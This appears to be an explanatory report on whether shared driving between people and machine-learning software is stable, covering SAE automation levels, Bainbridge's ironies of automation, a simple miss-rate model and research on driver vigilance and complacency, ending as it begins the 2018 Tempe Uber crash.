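# Machine-learning systems that need human correction: whether shared driving is a stable arrangement, and how it fails

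## Who does what when people and software share the driving

Shared driving is any arrangement in which a person and software each do part of the driving. The software is usually a machine-learning system, which learns its behaviour from examples, unlike older software, which follows rules written by a programmer. Many machine-learning systems work only because a person catches their mistakes, and cars provide the longest record of how well this works. It is an open question whether the arrangement can last, because a person who corrects good software has little to correct and may get worse at it.

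Krikorian (2026), in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay in The Atlantic, describes a failure of this kind. Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained drivers on when and how to step in if the car made a mistake. In his own Tesla he used Full Self-Driving, a feature that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must keep watching the road. He began with highways, then tried a local road and made a habit of it. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem*, an article openly hostile to Tesla's approach, reports that Krikorian was taking a son to a Boy Scouts meeting through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area, with his hands on the wheel, when the car hit a concrete wall in a turn. The crash wrote off the car and gave him a concussion, but his children were unhurt.

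*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post that reprints parts of the essay, includes his description of the last seconds. The steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, the car slowed in a way he did not expect, and he turned the wheel to take over. He admits that his memory is hazy and that some of his account comes from the son who was watching from the back seat. He does not know "exactly what the system was doing, or why".

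So the cause is unclear. The software may have made an error that Krikorian corrected too late. Or the software might have got round the corner on its own, and he made things worse by pulling on the wheel. That would be a harmful correction, meaning a human intervention that spoils a sound machine decision. The jerking wheel makes the first explanation more likely, but he had no way to check.

We also can't work out a crash rate from one crash. We would need to know how many miles the cars drove without crashing, and compare them with people driving similar roads unaided. Krikorian acknowledges that, by Tesla's count, its cars go millions of miles between serious incidents. But a driver was supposed to be watching during those miles, so the figure describes the software and the driver together. The software's own error rate could be much higher.

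### Watching, deciding, acting and answering

Driving can be split into four jobs. Watching means keeping track of the road and what the car is doing. Deciding means choosing the next manoeuvre, and acting means working the steering, accelerator and brakes. Answering means facing the consequences afterwards, from an insurer or in court.

In Krikorian's car, the software decided and acted while he watched, ready to take over both jobs without notice. He was also the only one held accountable. Electrek reports that his name went on the insurance report and Tesla's did not. Carscoops, a motoring news site, notes that Krikorian calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. When a complex automated system fails, the human operator absorbs the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

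The standard vocabulary for the first three jobs comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sorts driving features into six levels. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, simplifies the levels to whether you are still driving. You are driving at Levels 0 to 2, but not at Levels 3 to 5 while the feature is on.

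| SAE level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drives, and does the rest |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches throughout and corrects at any moment |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | May look away, but must drive when prompted, to keep the car safe |
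| 4, High Driving Automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions, and needs no human rescue | May have to drive to reach the destination, if the car has controls |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving, to any destination | Rides |

Engineers call the "set conditions" the operational design domain, which might be motorway traffic jams or one neighbourhood in good weather. A level applies to a feature, not a whole car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 once the driver switches its driving features off.

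The levels may be evenly spaced for the software, but they are not for the person. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 relieves the driver of some of the acting but none of the watching. Level 3 removes the watching, and Level 4 removes the duty to take over when the software can't continue. A Level 3 car prompts its driver because safety requires it, while the response to any prompt from a Level 4 car affects only whether the trip gets finished.

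SAE International's standard defines a level by the role that the design expects each party to play, whatever the party actually does. In its own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This is a sensible way to write a standard, but it means that "Level 2" records only what the designer expects people to do, and other evidence is needed to show whether they can do it.

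With a Level 2 feature, the driver is normally responsible for a crash, but the car maker can choose to take on that responsibility. For example, Electrek reports that the Chinese car maker BYD announced in July 2025 that it would pay for damage from crashes involving its automated parking feature, with no insurance claim needed.

### Four arrangements

Four ways of dividing the work between the person and the software matter for whether shared driving lasts. They differ most in who has to notice that something is wrong.

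Supervised driving is SAE Level 2. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver must watch the road throughout. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry description, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from other cars in a freeway jam. The driver has to be ready to take control "with or without warning". If the software fails without detecting the failure, it gives no warning, and only the driver can notice the problem.

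At Level 3, the driver is on call. In the same traffic jam, this driver may look away but must take over when the car prompts. The software now has to notice trouble, and the driver has to respond in time. A takeover is the process by which a person resumes control. The discussion beneath *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* separates takeovers that the computer starts from those that the human starts. Krikorian started his own takeover. The discussion assumes that the computer is wrong in both cases, but one commenter rightly objects that when the human starts the takeover, the human may be the one who is wrong.

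Remote assistance serves cars that have no driver. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document on automated vehicles, describes a car that meets circumstances beyond its design, brings itself to a condition of minimal risk, and can request help from a person elsewhere. That person sends guidance or suggestions and never controls the vehicle directly. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes driving, acting as the fallback when the software fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. The distinction is fairly new to the official vocabulary. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among that year's main additions. Robotaxi companies run their fleets roughly this way. The helper advises on an odd situation and usually has time to think, because the car has already dealt with the danger or is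 standing still.

In all three of these arrangements, the person compensates for the software's limits. With a crash-avoidance system, such as automatic emergency braking, the human drives instead, and the software monitors the driving and intervenes only when a crash is near. SAE International leaves these systems out of its levels because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The exclusion makes sense for a classification of driving tasks, but it means that anyone who thinks of automation as a progression from Level 0 to Level 5 will tend to overlook this kind of arrangement.

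### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why the human share of work divided between people and machines tends to turn out badly. The paper long predates these cars and is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

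Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him, but can automate only the tasks that designers know how to specify. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit human strengths. In practice, he has two duties, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. The judgement of how much to adjust, and when, decays first. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore take over as a novice and struggle to tell whether a strange response comes from the broken plant or from their own clumsy correction. Krikorian was similarly uncertain about his own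 crash. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so an out-of-practice operator faces a harder task than normal operation.

Knowledge also decays without use, because people more easily recall what they use often. She also described a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, the operator's picture of what the plant is doing and is about to do. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, while a driver who has to take over from software in a turn has a few seconds at most.

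Monitoring has a deeper flaw, because companies install an automatic system when it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a human can, the human cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge, writing about computers that followed explicit rules, called this task impossible. The supervisor of a machine-learning system does not even have written rules to compare its behaviour against.

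She concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the human. She called this perhaps the final irony. Car makers sell supervised driving to ordinary drivers who have nothing like that training.

The argument about control rooms is mostly reasoning, backed by small studies and a few anecdotes, such as one about a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. It indicates the direction of the effects but not their size. It may also apply less strongly to drivers, who have advantages that control-room operators lacked. Drivers can see the hazard itself through the windscreen, where an operator sees a dial, and most of them still drive by hand for part of every week, which should slow the loss of skill.

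Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Taken strictly, that would allow supervised driving only where a driver can see errors coming.

Two of her remedies anticipate arrangements now on the road. She advised letting a system shut itself down where that is simple and cheap, which is close to what a driverless car does when it stops and requests help. She also considered computers that counteract human error, and preferred that they check the effects of actions rather than their sequence, so that they need not infer what the human is trying to do. Emergency braking works this way, responding to an imminent collision whatever the driver intended. But in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel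 and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to her own discipline and argue that its standard tools (training, procedures, design and more automation) can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

### Three time scales

Here, an arrangement is stable if its safety does not decline with use and its makers have reason to keep it as the software improves. One condition can hold without the other, since a company might abandon a safe arrangement because it costs too much, or keep selling one that is becoming less safe. Safety can also decline at very different speeds, so it makes sense to consider stability over one drive, over months of use, and over years as the software improves.

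Over a single drive, the main threat is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Bainbridge, citing wartime-era research on watchkeeping, wrote that a person can maintain effective visual attention for at most about half an hour when very little happens.

Over months, drivers can fall into automation complacency, the habit of checking an automated system less than its real failure rate calls for. Krikorian's drift from highways to local streets may be an example, though nobody knows how much checking his car's real failure rate called for. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, compares automation to "giving people a sedative" in a 2024 Irish Times column, *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*.

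Automation bias is a separate failing in which people follow a machine's advice despite other available evidence against it. It can affect people who are paying full attention. The same column describes a Volvo test-track study in which almost 30 per cent of drivers let the car run into an object even though they were watching the road and had seen it coming.

Bainbridge's final irony begins to apply as the software improves over the years. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* repeats a thought experiment from 2017. Suppose cars became three times better than Waymo's were at that time, and people drove only when the software gave up. A typical person would take over once in 15,000 miles, which is less than once a year and perhaps 50 times in a lifetime. The test drivers of the time had well over 100,000 miles of ordinary driving experience. The scenario assumes that people stop driving by hand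 altogether. Owners of today's supervised cars still do some of the driving, so the scenario describes the far end of the trend. But each improvement in the software moves drivers closer to that point, because it gives them another road on which they no longer need to practise.

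## How machine errors and human misses combine

Software that makes fewer errors can still leave a car less safe if the person checking it gets worse quickly enough. A short formula shows how quickly.

Suppose a car covers a great many miles under supervision. The software makes e errors per mile, counting as an error anything that would end in a crash or other dangerous event if nobody stepped in. The driver corrects most of these in time but misses a share m, the miss rate, so e × m errors per mile get past both of them. Now and then the driver also makes a harmful correction. If that happens c times per mile, the failure rate of the pair is:

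r = e × m + c

The miss rate includes cases where the driver sees the error but brakes too late, as well as cases of inattention. The cause of Krikorian's crash is unclear, so it could belong to either term.

The first term comes from engineering work on test cars with safety drivers. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate part of the total failure rate by multiplying the software's failure rate by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with those failures. The second term, which covers bad interventions, is easier to forget. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) separated bad interventions from missed ones in short stories about a man called Hank and a self-driving car, where one drives and the other can override. Remote helpers can also intervene badly, for instance by telling a car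 to carry on when it has rightly stopped for a school bus.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented, and c is zero throughout.

| Car | Software errors (e) | Share missed (m) | Failures of the pair (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software, alert driver | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Software ten times better, driver much less alert | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 1 per 50,000 miles |
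| Software ten times better, driver somewhat less alert | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 1 per 200,000 miles |

The second car fails twice as often as the first because its software makes a tenth as many errors but its driver's miss rate is 20 times as high. In the third car, the miss rate is only five times that of the first, so the car fails less often than the first. Ignoring c, better software makes the pair of driver and software safer only if the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the errors shrink. With software ten times better, the pair here breaks even when the driver misses 1 error in 10.

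The miss rate can't go above 1, so more misses can't offset improvements in the software forever. Once the software is a hundred times better, at one error per 100,000 miles, it matches the first car and its alert driver even if nobody is watching. Until then, the software and its supervisor together can do worse than that first pair. That period could be long, and Koopman and Osyk warn that supervisors find it harder to keep a test car safe as its software matures.

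Software alone fails e times per mile, and the pair fails e × m + c times, where c is the rate of harmful corrections. The human therefore reduces failures only while c is less than e × (1 − m), the rate of errors that the human successfully corrects. In the first car, the driver could make almost one harmful correction per 1,000 miles before the software would do better alone. In the second, the limit is one per 12,500 miles. Harmful corrections can add many failures even when they are well below the limit. If the second driver made one every 20,000 miles, the pair would fail about once in 14,000 miles instead of once in 50,000.

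The second car still needs its driver, despite its poor record, because the driver catches four errors out of five. Without the driver, failures would be five times as common. Inattention by itself can't make a pair worse than the same software driving alone, since a driver who misses everything leaves the failure rate at e. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, argues that systems relying on human fallback "might actually be more dangerous than fully automated systems", because drivers need time to grasp the situation and have no formal training with the software. That could be true only if the drivers did active harm or the fully automated car had better software. The second is quite possible, since a company that can't rely on a driver to step in has to build a car that copes alone.

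Some evidence suggests that c may grow as software improves. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review written with office software in mind, cites a laboratory experiment on automation that greatly exceeded human ability. People felt they were contributing too little and so might intervene more often than necessary. This may not apply to drivers, many of whom turn the feature on in order to do less.

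### What the simple sum hides

The formula uses a single value for m, but drivers catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. Multiplying e by m gives the right answer only if m is the average over the errors this software makes. A miss rate measured on a different set of errors can be badly wrong.

Glare and fog can blind a camera, and they also make it hard for a person to see what the camera missed. Suppose a driver misses 1 in 100 of the software's errors in clear conditions but half of them in glare. If half of the errors happen in glare, the driver misses about 1 in 4 overall. Strigini (2021) argues that the benefit of an automatic safety monitor depends on which hazardous states the main system gets into. The same is true of a human monitor. The best monitor for a piece of software is one that fails in different conditions, but a person looking through a windscreen shares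 at least some of a camera's weaknesses.

In fog, the driver may also have to judge whether the software can still handle the conditions. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman asks how dense haze must be before it counts as the fog that a feature's instructions exclude. He thinks the car should enforce such limits itself, since a driver can't measure them.

Other errors happen too fast for an ordinary driver to counteract. Koopman's examples are sudden swerves and violent acceleration or braking. For these errors m is close to 1 however hard the driver concentrates, so they set a minimum failure rate that only better software can lower. Koopman calls them design defects and says supervisors should not take the blame for them.

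Drivers also learn which parts of the software to trust. Koopman imagines a car that stops at 999 stop signs and then runs the thousandth. He finds it hard to believe that any supervisor would still be ready to brake. Yet the same driver might watch closely at motorway exits if the car often made mistakes there. Drivers would then miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones.

A rising miss rate doesn't prove that people have become complacent, because the rate can also rise when engineers fix the easy errors first. In another invented example, the first car in the table makes 100 errors over 100,000 miles. Of these, 98 are familiar errors that the driver always catches, and two are unusual ones that the driver misses half the time, so car and driver together fail once. Engineers then fix 90 of the familiar errors. The software now makes a tenth as many errors, but the two unusual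 ones remain, so car and driver still fail once per 100,000 miles. The measured miss rate has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, although the driver is as alert as before.

Finally, r counts a scraped bumper and a head-on collision as one failure each. A fairer measure would weight each failure by the harm it does. A pair could fail less often and still hurt more people if the uncorrected errors happen at high speed.

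### Whether miss rates rise with automation

The best-known evidence on this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine took over. With more automation, people and machine together performed better when the automation worked, but people performed worse when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand. The team called this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree has further to fall.

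They measured it with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how consistently two rankings move together. More automation was associated with better routine performance across 16 experiments (+0.51), but with worse performance after a breakdown across the nine that tested one (−0.34). People's awareness of what was happening also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, from 11 experiments). The trade-off was much steeper when automation that supplies information was compared with automation that selects the action, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Those last two figures rest on six experiments at most, but they are closest to supervised driving, where the software chooses the manoeuvre and carries it out.

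These results support the direction of the worry but don't show how large the effect is. The team scored each comparison only by whether a difference was statistically significant, so a tau of −0.34 doesn't show whether people did slightly worse or ten times worse. That size matters because better software helps only if machine errors fall by a larger factor than human misses rise. The experiments also varied how much the machine did rather than how often it went wrong. And they tested complete breakdowns, whereas a supervising driver usually has to catch one bad move by software that otherwise keeps running.

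Most participants in the laboratory studies were students, and critics have focused on how far this is from skilled work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operating crews on realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of their plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness rose instead of falling as predicted. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one may not predict results in the other.

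Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections. The most important is that the automation in the simulator never failed. It was a computer system that guided operators through test procedures, and what went wrong was a valve in the plant. Their other objections were:

- The awareness test asked which readings mattered, and didn't ask what the readings were at that moment.
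- The operators' own ratings did show the predicted loss of involvement, and the paper played this down.
- With only eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect an effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance, which is half of the claimed trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

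The objection about the valve is strong for the miss rate, because an experiment in which the software makes no errors can't show how many of its errors people miss. The nuclear study does show that good automation can free experts to deal with other trouble, which matters for driving too, since most road hazards don't come from the software. But the critics are right that the effect remains unproven among professionals at their real work, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call this an open issue. A conference paper by Johnson (2025) still cites the 2014 result as showing "clear trade-offs", which is too confident given the dispute.

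Studies of driving tend to measure attention instead of missed errors. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who take up other tasks while using automation are less aware of the road than they are when driving manually. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on supervised driving as mixed, with some studies reporting many more glances away from the road and others disagreeing. Glances are also a poor substitute for m. In the Volvo test-track research mentioned earlier, published as *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), people supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car ahead swung out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

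That is a miss rate of 28 per cent for one staged error on a closed track. The figure doesn't show how the same people would have done with less reliable software, so it can't show that reliability caused the misses.

### Miss rates on real roads

Nobody appears to have measured m for ordinary owners on public roads. Measuring it would require counting every dangerous error the software made, including those that drivers corrected, which crash reports leave out. Counting takeovers isn't enough, because someone would still have to work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

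Waymo, the robotaxi company, has done this for its own test drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Each time an operator switched the automation off, Waymo simulated what its software would have done from that moment, using models of how other road users would have reacted. In more than 99.9 per cent of cases, the simulated car touched nothing. Many disengagements have nothing to do with danger, and others come from caution or impatience, as when an operator takes over because the car has slowed for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross. Such interventions belong in neither term of the formula unless they go wrong.

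The paper lists 47 contacts, of which 20 happened and 27 were only simulated. In two of the real ones, the operator took over but contact still followed, less severe than the simulation predicted. Waymo counts these two by their simulated outcomes, which makes 18 actual outcomes and 29 simulated ones. The 18 are mostly not errors by the software. In 14 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. The other four involved a pedestrian or cyclist bumping into a stationary car, a driver reversing into one, a driver changing lanes into one and a driver running a red light. An operator could have done little about most of these contacts, so they provide almost no evidence about m, and dividing 18 by 47 to get 38 per cent would not give a meaningful miss rate.

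Of the 29 simulated outcomes, 13 were above the lowest severity class, compared with 4 of the 18 actual ones, which suggests that the operators were preventing the worse collisions. Each of the two softened contacts would have to count as either a miss or a success in the formula. These results depend on Waymo's own models and on trained operators whose job was to watch. Owners of supervised cars have not had that training and probably miss more errors, but how many more is unknown.

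## Why attention fades when the software is usually right

People find it hard to watch for something that rarely happens, and psychologists knew this long before anyone sold a car that could steer itself. In the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed.

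The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His "clock test" replaced the radar screen with a dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and people had to spot the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on keeping watch comes from the same research. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

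Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks and feedback all helped people stay attentive. Drivers can take a break from supervising by driving the car themselves, but they get little feedback. A driver who looks away during a harmless software error may never find out about it.

According to the same chapter, people miss more signals when the signals are rare, brief or faint, or when they can't tell where or when the next one will appear. Dangerous software errors are often like this. People who practise with frequent signals also keep doing better after the signals become rare, while those who practise with rare signals keep doing worse. Months in a car that hardly ever makes a mistake give the driver practice with rare signals.

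### When software does most of the checking

Mackworth's volunteers watched the dial without any help. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied what happens when software does most of the watching and a person only has to catch what it misses. Across two experiments, forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems.

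*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, each a shift in one of four gauges. The software corrected most of them, and when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. For some participants, the software consistently caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every block. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the target and the fuel, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

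The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In each of the 11 later blocks, the group whose software varied in reliability did significantly better. After the fourth block, that group caught more than 80 per cent of the faults the software missed, while the group with constant reliability still caught few of them. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up. Both groups had caught most faults when they did the whole job by hand, so a difference in ability does not explain the result.

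When monitoring was the only task in the 1993 study, people caught the faults the automation missed very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or varied. Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task, but they may have done worse because their signals were shorter. The shifted gauge stayed visible for ten seconds, while Mackworth's double step was over in a moment. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that signals get easier to catch as they last longer, up to about four seconds. Many dangerous errors in traffic leave a driver less than ten seconds.

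The researchers had expected varying reliability to help, because they thought people form an opinion of a device early on and revise it only if its behaviour gives them a reason to. They were surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed 7 of 16 faults did no better or worse than people whose software missed 2.

This result complicates the worry that drivers will miss a larger share of errors as software improves. In this experiment, people missed more faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, even when it was poor. However, both levels of reliability were far too low for a car maker to sell, since even the better software missed one fault in eight. The result therefore doesn't show how people would behave with software that fails once in thousands of miles.

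### Watching the road in a simulator

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, reports a version of the vigilance task run in a driving simulator. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. Over that time, their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, although they only had to watch.

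The team repeated the 40-minute drive with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was about 20. The car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog and passed a car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second. Most were a safe distance from the road, but about 1 in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The drivers knew that the software could not detect these, and they had to press a button when they saw one.

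The drivers' hazard detection rate fell between the first ten minutes and the second, then levelled off. Rice Magazine's *Attention drivers* reports that even in the first ten minutes they detected at best close to 88 per cent of hazards, so they were missing about one in eight or more before they had much time to tire.

The experiment looks more like Mackworth's clock than a commute. In 40 minutes, a participant passed 600 or 1,200 waiting cars, of which 32 or 64 were dangerous. The owner of a supervised car may go weeks without a dangerous error, and when one comes it may be a lurch of the steering wheel, which is easier to notice than a bumper in fog. The experiment's hazards were therefore more frequent than those in real driving but harder to see, and it isn't clear which difference matters more.

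Cabrall et al. (2016) reviewed earlier work and found little overlap between the tasks that produce the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks in published driving experiments. They said that vigilance in real driving still needed defining. Moving the experiments onto public roads does not settle the matter. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested people in four cars, including a Tesla Model 3. They noted that nobody had yet shown that the usual detection task measures vigilance accurately in such cars on the road.

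Attention also declines when people drive by hand, but in a simulator study, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024), it declined more during automated driving. If that holds outside the simulator, supervising the software makes an existing weakness worse.

### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why detection falls. The disagreement matters because a remedy that follows from one explanation can do harm if another is correct.

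| Explanation | Why people miss more | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted attention | Watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover | The decline is faster when watching is harder, and lighter demands help |
| Boredom and mind-wandering | Too little happens to hold the person's attention | The decline is worse when watching is easier, and extra relevant work helps |
| Low expectation | People who rarely meet a danger want more evidence before they react | False alarms fall along with detections, and more frequent signals help |
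| Sensible allocation of effort | Checking good software takes time from other tasks | Misses rise when other tasks compete and when the software is more reliable |

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton designed their 60-driver experiment to test whether exhaustion or boredom makes attention fade. Some drivers had a harder version, with twice as many cars per minute or with cars that appeared unpredictably on the left or right. They caught fewer hazards, and the team concluded that they were overloaded. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a harder task should lower scores under almost any explanation. A faster decline in performance in the harder versions would be stronger evidence of overload. The analysis of detections showed no such effect, but with only 15 drivers in each condition, it could have missed one.

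*Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, argues instead that passive monitoring and monotony can cause the decline by themselves. Its example of such passive work is a partly automated motorway drive in a simulator. The stress ratings in Greenlee's experiments seem to count against boredom as an explanation, but they don't rule it out, because having to concentrate on something dull can be stressful.

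Older laboratory work is also inconclusive. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one study in which watching three displays at once made the decline much steeper. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Giving a driver more to do could therefore help or hurt, and researchers can't yet say when it would do one or the other.

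Low expectation is easier to test, because signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a danger. One is poor sensitivity, meaning that the person can't tell danger from safety. The other is a strict criterion, meaning that the person wants a lot of evidence before reacting. If H is the share of dangers that people report and F is the share of safe events that they wrongly report as dangers, then sensitivity is:

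d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a driver at first reports 84 per cent of dangers and also reports 16 per cent of safe events as dangerous. That gives a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. Half an hour later, the same driver reports 50 per cent of dangers and about 2 per cent of safe events, which gives 0 − (−2), again 2. The driver now misses half the dangers but can still tell them from safe events as well as before.

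In many vigilance studies, the decline is mostly a change of criterion like this one, and people may simply be learning how rare the signals are. The 60-driver experiment could have encouraged this, because 10 per cent of the waiting cars were dangerous in the practice drive but only about 5 per cent were in the main drive. False alarms fell along with detections as the drive went on, as they would if participants were adjusting to the lower rate. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* also says that sensitivity falls when events come fast and signals are hard to see. Both were true in the fog, so both causes may have contributed.

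Some drivers in the Volvo test-track study hit an object they were looking at. A strong expectation that the car would deal with the object might explain this, whereas poor eyesight can't. If so, training drivers to react on weaker evidence should help them miss fewer hazards. But they would also intervene unnecessarily more often, and some of those corrections would be harmful.

The last explanation, sensible allocation, fits one of Parasuraman's results very well. People missed faults when they had two other tasks and caught them when they had none, and the instructions had told them to concentrate on the other tasks. But people who divide their effort sensibly should check more often when the software misses 7 faults in 16 than when it misses 2, and the participants showed no sign of doing so. It seems most likely that other tasks compete for attention and that people are also slow to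 learn how much checking the software needs.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), DeLucia offers another possibility, that people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. This doesn't fit her experiment very well, because the participants knew that the software could not see the hazards and so had no reason to leave the watching to the car.

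The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to this use of the word in 2004, arguing that "complacency" renames what needs explaining. We say the driver missed the hazard because he was complacent, and we infer that he was complacent because he missed the hazard. This explanation fits every accident, so no evidence could count against it. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves admitted in 1992 that the term was poorly defined. The definition they quoted, from NASA's aviation incident database, combined a feeling (self-satisfaction), a belief (that all is well) and a behaviour (not watching).

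Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the wider criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure related concepts, such as trust in automation, through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

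The reply works if researchers measure attention directly. An eye tracker can show that a driver has stopped looking at the road before anything goes wrong, so the evidence of complacency doesn't depend on the failure it is meant to explain. The 1993 experiment is weaker on this point because it inferred complacency from missed faults. But it also predicted when people would miss them, which a mere label for the misses could not do.

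Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that we can't say someone checks too little unless we know how much checking is enough. Even a sensible person who has other work to do will miss some failures. In the gauge experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only about half the faults. Whether that is too seldom depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much the other tasks matter.

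As the software improves, each glance at the road is less likely to catch an error, so a driver who weighs a glance against reading a message may look at the road less and less. If the software makes one dangerous error in ten hours of driving and each error is visible for four seconds, a glance at a random moment has a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding an error in progress. If the software makes errors a tenth as often, the chance drops to 1 in 90,000.

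Checking less often could be reasonable if a missed error cost only a few pounds, but a missed error can kill someone. People outside the car also share the risk, and they have no say in how often the driver looks up. The driver may therefore still need to watch constantly, however unrewarding that feels. Drivers also can't work out the odds of an error, because nobody publishes the error rate of the software alone.

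### The Uber test car in Tempe

Training does not cure inattention, which suggests that ignorance is not its only cause. The best-known evidence is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software was driving, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

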